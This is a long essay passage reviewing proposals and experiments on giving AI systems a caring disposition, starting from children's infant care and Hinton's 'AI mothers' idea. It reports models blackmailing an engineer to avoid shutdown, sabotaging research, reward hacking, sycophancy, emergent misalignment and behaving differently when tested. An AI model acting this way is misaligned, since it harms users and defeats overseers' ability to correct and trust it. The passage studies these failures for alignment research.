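Even this loss may be partly due to how Kramer and Veile counted, because they recorded playing while minding a baby as care. Bridgers and Fox point out that children in foraging societies often look after younger ones in mixed-age playgroups, where each child has fairly little to do and can keep playing. But each sample had only 27 to 43 children, so Kramer and Veile could have missed moderate losses of schooling or work. They also measured time in education rather than how much the children learned.

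Kramer and Veile think children may do so much of the caring simply because their families give up little by having them do it. A nine-year-old, for example, isn't strong or skilled enough for most adult work. If so, children would often be caretakers even if they gained nothing from the practice, and the amount of care they give isn't evidence for the learning-to-mother hypothesis.

Girls carry more of the burden than boys. Whiting and Edwards report that girls stay closer to home because of infant care and housework, while boys go off with the animals and see more of their friends. Other people also interrupt girls more often to make them do something else.

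Some children do far more child care than the average. Some Maya girls spent as much as 30% of the day on it, or over three hours. In Nyansongo, mothers worked in their gardens for four or five hours a day and left one child, usually under ten, in charge of the baby. Kramer and Veile's reassuring results come mostly from children who did much less child care than this and often had other relatives nearby to take the baby when they wanted to stop.

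## Proposals to give AI systems a caring disposition

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks people will be safe alongside AI much smarter than themselves only if it cares about them as a mother cares about her baby. If he is right, someone has to work out how to make AI care. One possible approach is to give it practice at caregiving. Some female animals look after infants better once they have handled a few, but the evidence is mixed, and a language model differs from a young monkey in ways that matter for the comparison.

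### Hinton's AI mothers

Hinton made the proposal on 12 August 2025 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants," he said, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’*. Egan's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* reports his argument that a smart AI system will soon adopt the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control. He argues that keeping such a system submissive won't work because it will find ways around the restrictions, and that it may be able to control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy.

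Hinton argued that a mother and her baby are the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He said it wasn't clear to him how to build maternal instincts into AI systems, but that researchers had to work on it.

Hinton told Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that a mother can't tolerate the sound of her baby crying, that hormones reward her for nurturing it, and that she genuinely cares. This explains what motivates a human mother, but a training method would need something in the machine that has the same effect as the crying and the hormones.

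Zhao also reports Hinton's answers to two objections. Most mothers wouldn't switch off their maternal instincts, because their children would suffer, and Hinton thinks an AI that could rewrite its own code would keep its instincts for the same reason. This is a good argument if the AI already cares about people more than about anything else, but it doesn't show how to create that care. An AI would also be just as reluctant to give up a distorted form of care. Hinton thinks other AI mothers would have to control a "rogue AI mother". They might fail if they had all learned to care in the same way and shared the same flaw.

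Hinton has kept repeating the proposal in 2026. *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles* (Boran, 2026) mentions a Canadian radio segment in February, and *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (TechNews, 2026) covers a spring summit in New York. In October he told a festival audience in Tenerife that a superintelligence should be like a mother programmed to look after a helpless baby, rather than like an obedient assistant, according to *KI als Mutter* (Magdaleno, 2026). *Geoffrey Hinton, uno de los padres de la IA* (Fabbretti, 2026) reports that he wants AI to care about people even more than about itself. It also reports his complaint that almost nobody is working on the problem, which suggests he still had no method to recommend.

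Babies have less control over their mothers than Hinton's model requires. Most of the monkeys that Harlow raised without mothers neglected or abused their own first infants, and crying works only on a mother already disposed to respond. Maternal care is also temporary, as weaning shows. Mothers reserve it mostly for their own young, so an AI that treated one company or country as its baby could be very dangerous to everyone else.

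### Li, LeCun and other critics

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and longtime friend of Hinton's, told CNN that his proposal was "the wrong way to frame it". She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and thinks nobody should have to give up their dignity to a powerful tool. She had argued in *AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024) that tools have no values of their own, only those of the people who make and govern them.

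Li and Hinton disagree mainly about whether people can stay in charge. If AI remains a tool, nobody needs it to be a mother, and asking it to be one gives up control without any benefit. If it becomes an agent that people can't overrule, Li's principle describes what we should want but not how to get it. Hinton accepts the loss of control that Li objects to. He told Zhao that in his picture "we are the babies", and that technology leaders would probably resist the idea for that reason.

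Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, seemed to agree with Hinton. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"* quotes him as calling the proposal "a simplified version" of his own, which he calls objective-driven AI. He would hardwire a system so that it can only act to pursue the objectives people give it, within guardrails. But The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists subservience to humans among those guardrails, along with empathy, and Hinton thinks subservience is bound to fail. LeCun's other examples are simple rules, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. Engineers can probably write a rule like that, but it is far from obvious how they would specify empathy.

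LeCun regards such guardrails as the machine equivalent of instincts. He adds that, as a side effect of parental instincts, people and many other animals befriend and nurture helpless creatures of other species, even ones they might otherwise eat. This is close to the by-product hypothesis about infant handling. Observations of monkeys suggest that we shouldn't rely on this side effect for protection, since females who are careful with their own infants can be rough with other females' infants.

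Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI and now heads the AI alignment company Softmax, would rather build collaborative relationships between people and AI than try to instil human values in it. In this approach, neither side depends on the other as a baby depends on its mother. But a collaborator may leave once it no longer needs the other party, and Hinton proposed giving AI a mother's disposition because he feared that it won't need us.

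Boran calls Hinton's maternal metaphor sexist because it assumes that care is feminine and that self-sacrifice comes naturally to women. She also notes that "maternal instinct" is a contested idea even in people, and she prefers governance and accountability. The objection to the word "maternal" is fair, since males of some species, such as owl monkeys, do much of the infant care. But Hinton could drop the word and keep the proposal. Governance doesn't replace the proposal, because a regulator who wanted safe AI would still need to know what makes a system treat people well.

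Boran also summarises the philosopher Paul Thagard's objection that maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. On this view, a machine can at best simulate caring, with no guarantee that it will still act caringly once incentives change. Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* quotes a reply that agrees with Thagard but argues that biochemistry is not the whole problem, because simulated emotion is "strategic and unreasonable".

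The argument from chemistry seems hasty. Even virgin rats come to care for pups after enough contact, so the hormones of pregnancy are not the only route to care. For safety, whether a machine keeps treating people well also matters more than whether it feels anything. Hinton believes that current systems are already conscious, and LeCun and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman disagree, but Hinton's proposal doesn't depend on whether they are. The argument about incentives is stronger, because a system that behaves kindly because kindness has always been rewarded may stop when it no longer is.

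### Raising an AI

The psychologist Alison Gopnik also starts from parents and children, but in her account people are the parents. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, she observes that every generation faces a version of the alignment problem, the problem of making an intelligent system's goals agree with ours. Children are intelligent and autonomous, and caregivers somehow pass on values to them while leaving them free to change or reject those values. Caregivers do this partly by giving children a protected place to explore. If truly autonomous AI ever exists, Gopnik thinks, people will have to care for it and help it form goals of its own.

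In his 2025 book *Raising AI*, the computer scientist De Kai similarly asks people to think of themselves as parents of the AI systems that learn from their behaviour.

Hinton's proposal requires an AI that never stops caring about people, whereas Gopnik thinks a good upbringing produces someone who can reject what their parents taught them. That ability is healthy in a teenager but would be alarming in a superintelligence. Human parents can take that risk because a child grows up to be roughly as powerful as everyone else. Gopnik, Levi and Ugolnik (2025) describe care as intrinsically asymmetrical, since the carer has resources that the other person lacks. People would have that advantage over a young AI but not over a mature one.

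Babies are also born inclined to seek comfort and attach themselves to whoever provides it, and parents build on that. The advice to raise an AI rather than program it is therefore incomplete until someone specifies what inclinations the machine would start with. Another difficulty is that care typically arises in close personal relationships, as Gopnik (2023) points out in *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy*. A system that talks to millions of people whose interests conflict is in a very different position from a parent.

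### How training can change a model's disposition

A language model learns to predict the next word by training on an enormous amount of text. Its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its network, store what it has learned. A model has a caring disposition if it tends to act for people's good in many kinds of situations, including ones its developers never tested and ones where nobody is checking.

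Developers can try to give an AI system a caring disposition with a specification, a written statement of how the system should act and why. They can also have the model imitate examples, such as conversations in which an assistant notices that someone is in distress, or stories about characters who look after others. Or they can have the model practice by acting in a situation, then use feedback on its actions to change it.

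| Method | What the model gets | Nearest case among animals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | A written account of good conduct and the reasons for it | None |
| Imitation | Examples of others behaving well | Virgin mice that watched a mother retrieve pups |
| Practice | Feedback on its own behaviour | Young vervets that carried infants |

A specification can work without any training if developers put it in the instructions that the model reads before each conversation. This leaves the weights unchanged, and the effect may disappear when the instructions are removed. In training, however, all three methods change the same weights, and the arithmetic can be nearly identical.

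In imitation, someone supplies a good response y to a situation x, and each training step adjusts the weights to raise log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives y in x. In the simplest form of practice, the model produces y itself, and the same adjustment is multiplied by how far the response's score is above or below the average, so a response becomes more likely if it scores above average and less likely if it scores below. Training on the text of a specification is imitation, with the document as y. Developers can also use the specification to write the examples, or give it to the grader as a scoring guide.

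So "practice rather than specification" describes a difference in data and feedback. The training procedure does not put stated principles in one part of the network and practised habits in another, although the results may still differ.

Learning from examples and learning from practice may differ partly because practice can strengthen only what the model already does sometimes. Suppose the model responds with real care once in 1,000 attempts. Then 100 attempts would include a caring response less than 10% of the time, so there would usually be nothing to reward. If examples first raised the rate to one in ten, 100 attempts would almost certainly include several. The advantage of practice is that the model gets feedback on its own mistakes, including ones that nobody would think to put in an example.

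### The argument from animals

Someone who wants to infer from animals that an AI must practise caring needs four premises:

1. Animals need practice with infants in order to look after them well.
2. Practice gives an animal the wish to care as well as the skill.
3. A language model without practice is in the same position as an animal without practice.
4. Feedback in training can do for a model what an infant's responses do for an animal.

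The conclusion is that a caring disposition has to come from practice and that a written specification can't produce it.

The claim that animals need practice at caring for infants is true of some species at most. The best evidence for it comes from captive cotton-top tamarins, but practice when young brought no clear benefit to wild cotton-top tamarins or to rats. Watching others care for infants sometimes helps too, as it seems to have done for the caged rhesus females. If this applies to AI at all, it supports giving AI systems examples of caregiving as well as practice.

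Practice improves an animal's skill more clearly than it creates the wish to care. The chimpanzee Barbara seemed willing to look after her first baby but lacked the ability. Contact with pups does make virgin rats willing to care for them, but probably by activating circuits the rats already have. Many of the abused rhesus females abused their own infants despite having grown up around others.

This matters for AI because Hinton worries that a superintelligence might not want to look after people, even though it would know how.

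A model without practice lacks the evolved circuits for care that an inexperienced animal has, and the hormones that trigger them at birth. But it is much better off in other ways, because it has learned from a vast record of people looking after each other, in medical advice, novels, memoirs and letters, which a young vervet doesn't have. Hinton told Zhao that enough text could in principle teach a system how the world works, though inefficiently.

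Learning about care from text does not by itself make a model caring. That text also includes cruelty, neglect and fraud, and a model that predicts text well can continue a story about an abuser as fluently as one about a nurse. Training therefore has to make the model reliably act like the nurse, which is a different task from teaching a monkey to hold a newborn. A specification might well help, because the model has already learned what words like "kind" and "neglect" mean, and the specification can use them to describe the character it should have.

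The comparison between feedback in training and an infant's responses is weak too. A hungry baby keeps crying no matter what its carer says. A grader, whether a person or another model, usually sees only a response and can give a high score to advice that sounds kind but does harm. If it does, the model learns to sound kind. Fabbretti cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which warned that some models can distinguish a test from real use and adjust their behaviour. Such a model might behave caringly only when it detects that it is being scored.

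A real infant's reactions are also an imperfect guide to good care, since a carer who only wanted the crying to stop could use candy or leave the room. Gopnik describes the same problem in social media, where algorithms that maximise attention feed people outrage that makes them miserable. So replacing the grader with the reactions of real users would not be enough. Animals have a further safeguard, because evolution shaped what a mother finds rewarding over many generations in which badly tended infants died. Developers have to invent a scoring rule without that history. They could score a model on how people were doing weeks later, but that feedback would be slow and hard to trace to any one response.

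Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion about specifications wouldn't follow. Animal studies compare practice with no practice or with watching, not with instruction in written values. The lessons in Roots of Empathy come closest to such instruction, but the program combined them with visits from a baby, so the trials can't separate the effects of instruction from those of contact.

Hunger can make virgin mice attack pups, but not if the mice are already used to them. This may be the animal finding most useful to AI developers, because practice might similarly make a model's care harder to disrupt when caring conflicts with another goal. Developers could test this by training otherwise identical models on a specification, on examples or on practice, and then putting each in unfamiliar situations where treating people well would set back another of its goals.

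## Experiments on how language models acquire caring dispositions

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has come closest to running such a test. In 2025 its researchers placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas where doing harm would help the model reach its goal, and some models, including Claude, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company then tried to train this behaviour out of Claude, and which attempts also improved its behaviour in situations unlike the training.

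In one dilemma, Claude handles email and has the goal of serving American interests. It reads that a man called Kyle is about to decommission it and is having an affair. Models that blackmailed him typically reasoned that they couldn't serve the goal once they were shut down. One wrote that the threat could count as blackmail but decided to make it anyway. Other dilemmas offered a chance to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. A caring disposition requires more than refusing to do these things, but the dilemmas do test the situation that worries Hinton, in which treating a person decently means the system must give up one of its goals.

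Unlike the chimpanzee Barbara, the blackmailing model lacked the inclination to behave well rather than the knowledge.

Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats and so barely covered situations like the dilemmas, where the model acts on its own and uses software tools. In the dilemmas, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction, about how AIs behave. In one version of the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Apparently the safety training had shaped a character whose conduct the model didn't fully carry into other roles.

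### Drill, reasons and advice

Kutasov and colleagues generated tens of thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the test and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant never misbehaved. The transcripts totalled about 30 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

They then kept the dilemmas and changed the responses. They gave the model extra instructions while it wrote the new examples, such as to think carefully about the role of AI in the world and to act openly and within established rules, and deleted these instructions before training. The assistant in the new examples still refused, but more often explained its refusal in terms of its values. After training on these examples, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. Some comparisons used exactly 8,000 transcripts per dataset and gave similar results, so the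 amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

In the most efficient dataset, the user faced the dilemmas rather than the AI. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or dodging oversight, and the model gave thoughtful advice.

| What Claude Sonnet 4 trained on | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with the right choice | 30 million | 15% |
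| The same kind of dilemmas, with reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| More dilemmas with reasons | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users, without a final rewrite | Not given | 19% |

Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broad automated audit of the models' behaviour. The model trained on advice did best overall, ahead of models trained on ten or more times as much drill. Anthropic had used the drill to train a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Released models differ in many ways, so the experimental models are better evidence here.

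Drilling a model narrowly on a test also means that the test no longer gives much warning. A developer who drilled a model on blackmail and then saw no blackmail would learn little about whether it was safe. The drilled model is a bit like a juvenile macaque who often nuzzles infants but hardly ever carries one, because it has met the situation many times without learning much that it can use elsewhere.

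But training against a measured failure sometimes generalizes beyond the tests it targets. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods reduced each failure, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had not trained for, to multi-turn audits, and to larger models. The agents targeted several benchmarks at once, which probably made it harder to succeed by learning the quirks of one. Generalizing to new tests for deception is also a smaller step than generalizing from blackmail to misconduct in general.

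### Is giving advice a kind of practice?

The advice training was technically imitation, because nobody scored the model's own attempts. Kutasov and colleagues mention that they have also used the same sets of situations for practice, with suitable rewards, and saw similar effects, but they give no figures. If that holds up, the content of the good responses mattered more than whether the model copied them or got feedback on its own attempts.

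Advising is closer to practice in the everyday sense. To advise well, the model has to weigh what a person wants against the harm to others, and it needs the same judgement when it faces a dilemma itself. Nothing in the conversation threatens the model, so it gets no practice at resisting temptation. Surprisingly, it still behaved better under threat.

The last row of the table suggests that training on advice was not enough by itself. Claude wrote each response with instructions to follow Anthropic's constitution, the company's specification for Claude. It then reread the whole exchange alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit. Without that rewrite, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training and worse than with plain drill.

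The experiments show that good ethical reasoning about someone else's problem can transfer to the model's own conduct. They don't show that advising teaches this better than acting does, because Kutasov and colleagues didn't rewrite the drill responses with the same care. When both kinds of response came from a model with extra instructions and neither was rewritten, drill did far better on the test (3% against 19%, where lower is better), though it probably also had much more data.

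They also rely heavily on the written constitution as a guide for revising responses. It's unclear how much of the improvement came from the constitution and how much from having a second draft. Rewriting the responses without consulting the constitution would be an easy way to find out.

### Documents and stories about good conduct

Kutasov and colleagues also tried teaching the constitution more directly. They had models write documents that discuss it or describe Claude living up to it, along with fictional stories about AIs that behave well. They trained a base model, which had only learned to predict text, on this material and then on general chat examples. The stories weren't designed to address blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large set of these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

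This is the closest Kutasov and colleagues come to showing that a specification can change a model's behaviour without practice, although a story is also an example. The stories narrated the AI character's thoughts and actions, and showed it setting boundaries and staying calm. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of between 1.3 and 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological detail mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

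When Kutasov and colleagues turned the documents into chats in which Claude answered questions about its values, the models recalled the constitution less accurately. The researchers suspect that a model treats documents as information about the world, whereas invented facts in a chat may teach it that the assistant makes things up.

Models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less. However, the extra documents could have improved recall and behaviour separately, so knowing the text may not have caused the improvement in behaviour. The models were doing more than reciting the text, but they hadn't fully identified with the character, because they answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think.

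Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller model, three of which had first learned from constitutional documents, and then gave all four practice in situations designed to teach harmlessness. The advantage from the documents and good examples persisted through this practice. In a separate experiment, practice improved scores on the dilemmas faster when the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the situations, even though the model never needed the tools. The benefit of this variety added to that of the documents.

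Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, introduced the lesson even earlier, during pretraining. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, roughly 1% of this text was synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. They then asked each base model to choose between a good and a harmful action in 4,174 short scenarios, about a third of which were unrelated to any of the synthetic documents.

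| Early training text | Harmful choices, scenarios like those in the documents | Harmful choices, other scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45% to 9% overstates the effect, since the model had read about 2,800 documents for each scenario. The 6% result is more convincing, although the same AI system wrote both sets of questions in the same two-choice form. Removing text about AI helped much less than adding good examples. Tice and colleagues point out that their good documents often show an AI considering the harmful action and rejecting it, and a model that has read almost nothing about AI has no such examples to learn from.

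All the models then had the same ordinary training as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose earlier training data included text about well-behaved AIs chose harmful actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one run of each kind, so it's hard to say how much luck contributed, though a 25-point gap would take a lot of luck.

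In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a much less encouraging result. OpenAI's researchers trained models about the size of the company's o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents, about either good or bad AIs, then trained them further on mathematics and coding, with no safety training. On the original two-choice questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. On more realistic tests, the order mostly disappeared. One of these tests measured sustained concern for human well-being in areas such as health, education and law, which is closer to a caring disposition than what most safety tests measure. The model trained on documents about bad AIs did better on this test than the one trained on documents about good AIs.

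Both models also did better than one that had read neither kind of document, on that test and on blackmail. Reading about AI ethics may therefore account for part of the benefit, whether the AIs described behave well or badly. Kutasov and colleagues report no comparison group that read about badly behaved AIs, so it could also explain part of the fall from 65% to 19% in their study. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the documents about good AIs worked better than the documents about bad ones on OpenAI's own blackmail test.

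The laboratories' results more likely conflict because Anthropic's material described how one named character thinks, and because Anthropic followed it with some training in good conduct. The amount of text explains the conflict poorly, since Anthropic saw an effect from 14 million tokens of stories, while OpenAI used about 340 million tokens.

### Training a character from a written statement

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published a complete method for training a language model to take on a character described in a short statement. They wrote 11 first-person statements of about ten sentences each, for characters ranging from sarcastic to deeply loving, and used them to train three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B).

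First, a larger model with the statement in its instructions answered questions, and the small model learned to prefer those answers to its own. In the second stage, the small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its new character, held 2,000 conversations with itself, and trained on both. Nobody scored its conduct at this stage, so the training was more like rehearsing a character than practising care.

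The trained characters held up better than ones that existed only in the model's instructions. Maiya and colleagues told the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves, and characters created by instructions alone frequently broke down. In another test, the original model gave a bland first answer and the trained model had to continue. A classifier then tried to recognise the intended character. Its score, where 1 is perfect, rose as follows when training included the second stage:

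| Model | First stage only | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

A written statement can therefore produce a stable manner, but these tests mainly measure style, so it remains unclear whether the statement also produces care. When asked where to buy steroids, the caring version of Llama refused like the others, only more gently. The method also worked for a malicious character that hides bad advice behind apparent helpfulness.

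Training a model to be warm may even make it less accurate. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model avoids common falsehoods, Qwen fell from 54.7% to 47.4% after training on the loving character. That drop is well outside the margin of error Maiya and colleagues give, though they regard the changes in ability as minimal for every character except the malicious one. The other two models showed no such drop, so it may be specific to Qwen.

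Two of the statements describe different ideas of care. The "loving" assistant validates feelings and offers kind, hopeful support. The "flourishing" assistant tells hard truths and puts the good of humanity first. To compare them, Maiya and colleagues repeatedly had each model choose one of two traits to adopt, and another model judged which it had chosen. The flourishing character leaned more towards ethics and less towards sycophancy, while the loving one was gentler and more contemplative. Someone who wants to train a caring AI therefore has to decide which kind of care the statement should describe.

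### When approval stands in for welfare

Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear. It resembles care, since a sycophantic model pays close attention to the person and tries to please them, but it aims at their approval. Sycophancy and care lead to different behavior when something that would help a person would also disappoint them.

Practice easily makes a model sycophantic if its responses are scored by user approval. Suppose a user shows a model a business plan with a serious flaw, and rates a frank response 6 out of 10 and a flattering one 8 (these numbers are invented). If the model gives each response half the time, the average is 7, so the frank response scores 1 below average and the flattering one 1 above. Every round of practice therefore makes flattery more likely, and the ratings don't account for the money the user later loses.

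Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that people sometimes prefer a well-written flattering answer to a correct one, and that models trained to predict people's preferences sometimes score the flattering answer higher too. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering. It later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably made the problem worse.

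Anthropic ran into a related problem with its drill. Kutasov and colleagues tried selecting examples with the preference model that scored responses in Claude's ordinary training, and this worked even worse than only checking that the assistant had refused the bait. They think the preference model, like Claude at the time, was poor at judging how to behave in such dilemmas.

None of these experiments measured how people fared after talking to a model. OpenAI's test of concern for well-being comes closest, but it scores what the model writes, and the researchers used it only after training. A model could score well by discussing long-term outcomes at length and still leave its users no better off.

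### Practice that teaches the wrong thing

Training a model to do one narrow bad thing can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts how Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training well-behaved models to write code with security holes. The models then gave toxic and harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. On a selected set of questions, the retrained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about a fifth of the time.

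Models trained on secure code didn't change in this way. Neither did models trained on equally unsafe code that the user had requested for teaching, so writing insecure code can't by itself explain the change. A plausible explanation is that the model learns what sort of assistant would write the code in that situation. An assistant that slips security holes into a stranger's program is malicious, but providing them for a class is helpful.

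Betley and colleagues' models learned by imitating examples. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found the same spread in a model that learned through practice, in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for instance by making a program pass its tests dishonestly. They had a model that had read about such tricks practise on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. Once it learned to cheat, it also began to sabotage safety research and cooperate with malicious people, though nobody had rewarded it for either. Ordinary safety training with chats then made it behave well in chats but not when it worked as an agent. Kutasov and colleagues blame a similar gap for Claude 4's blackmail.

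MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that telling the model during practice that cheating was acceptable mostly prevented the other misconduct, although the model still learned to cheat.

This technique is called inoculation prompting. A paper named after it, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), sketches why it might work, and a simplified version fits on one line. Let T be how strongly a model shows some trait, and T* the level that the feedback rewards. Training under an instruction closes the gap between T* and the level that the instruction already produces by itself. Some fraction k of that change carries over to situations without the instruction:

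change without the instruction = k × (T* − T with the instruction, before training)

Suppose a model normally cheats on 5% of tasks and the feedback pushes cheating up to 90%. Ordinary training then adds 85 percentage points. If the model already cheats on 80% of tasks when told that it may, training under that instruction adds only 10 points. With k at one half, half of that increase carries over to tasks without the instruction, so the model cheats on 10% of them. Real networks may not follow such a simple rule, but it illustrates the main idea that training changes a model little when it reinforces behavior that the instructions already produce.

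The same reasoning suggests a way to teach good behaviour more strongly. Kutasov and colleagues put an instruction to be ruthless in front of highly ethical responses during training. The instruction makes a model behave worse, so learning to respond ethically despite it requires a larger change. They report that misbehaviour fell by more than it did without the instruction.

Inoculated models can still become misaligned under some prompts, though. Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), describes models trained to write insecure code while instructed that they were malicious, evil assistants. They behaved normally when given no instruction or asked to be helpful, honest and harmless, but easily became misaligned again when told that they were evil. Even an instruction that only mentioned writing insecure code had this effect to some degree. *Conditional misalignment*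 (2026) warns more generally that common remedies can hide misalignment behind such triggers. A developer who tested only the default behaviour would conclude that the training had worked.

Training a model on examples of good behaviour doesn't reliably protect it from the effects of bad training later. Tice and colleagues found that their documents about well-behaved AIs did not prevent emergent misalignment. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. The effect of their documents survived later training, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour.

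### How far good training carries

Anthropic's researchers differ in how optimistic they sound. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December for the team that studies what happens inside Claude, Lindsey (2026) said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Seven months earlier, Kutasov and colleagues had emphasised how well their best methods generalised. The two positions are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the more obvious methods generalised badly, but Lindsey's assessment is a reason not to treat the best results as typical.

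Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Training on reasons teaches a model to give good explanations, but if the model does more of its reasoning unwritten, a good explanation is weaker evidence of what produced the behaviour.

New failures have also kept appearing. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers. A score of zero for blackmail is little evidence that a model will avoid these. A model might coach a whistleblower out of concern for the public, so a caring disposition could itself lead to behaviour that developers regard as misaligned.

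### A fair comparison of specification and practice

A laboratory comparing specification with practice would have to decide what "equal data" means. Matching the number of tokens would not work, because a practising model writes millions of tokens itself, and those mostly repeat what it has already learned. If the model practises in 8,000 situations and gets a score with ten possible values in each, the scores contain at most 8,000 × log₂ 10, or about 26,600 bits. That is roughly 3.3 kilobytes, the size of 550 words of plain text.

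The comparison would be fairer if every group used the same written statement of values as its source, the same amount of computing and, where the method uses them, the same situations. All the groups would start from copies of one base model with the same basic training in conversation.

| Group | What it trains on |
| --- | --- |
| Specification | Documents explaining the statement and its reasons, with no worked situations |
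| Examples | Good responses to 8,000 situations, written by another model that follows the statement |
| Practice | Its own responses to the same situations, scored by a grader that uses the statement |
| Both | Half the specification documents, then half the practice |
| Control | Documents about AI and ethics that recommend no particular conduct |

The experiment includes a control group because OpenAI found that even documents about bad AIs can help. The laboratory should also run the examples group twice, once with stated reasons and once without, because reasons made a large difference in Anthropic's drill.

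In animals, it would be useful to test whether young vervets learn more from carrying an infant than from watching another juvenile carry it in exactly the same way. The same comparison would be pointless in a language model, because acting has a lasting effect on the model only through the changes that training makes to its weights. An identical copy trained on the first model's responses and scores, in the same order, would end up the same without having acted. This is why the examples in the table come from a different model, since the feature worth testing is learning from one's own mistakes.

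None of the groups should train on anything like the final tests. Some tests should put the model in charge of a task where looking after a person interferes with its assigned goal. Others should require it to give unwelcome news, or give it a different name and tell it to drop any role-play. The laboratory should then train every model on an unrelated skill, such as coding, and repeat the tests, because a caring disposition is of little use if later training removes it.

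Each group also needs several models, trained from different random starting points. If misbehaviour varies by about 5 percentage points between models with the same training, about five models per group would usually be enough to detect a 10-point difference between two groups, while a 5-point difference would take about 17 per group. Training that many is affordable for small models but not for the largest ones, whose results might well differ.

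If specification works mainly by establishing which character the model should be, the specification group should do well in unfamiliar situations but perhaps become less caring when the model's name changes. If practice builds a more robust caring disposition, the practice group should remain more caring when another goal conflicts with care. The practice group might also do worst of all if the grader is easy to fool.

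The laboratory could split the practice group in two and change only how each half is scored. Both halves would talk to the same simulated users over twenty conversations each. The first half would get the users' ratings after every conversation. The second would get a single score at the end for how each user's health, money and friendships had turned out, according to rules hidden from both the model and the user. If the first half became more popular with its users but left them worse off than the second half did, it would have learned sycophancy from the same amount of practice.
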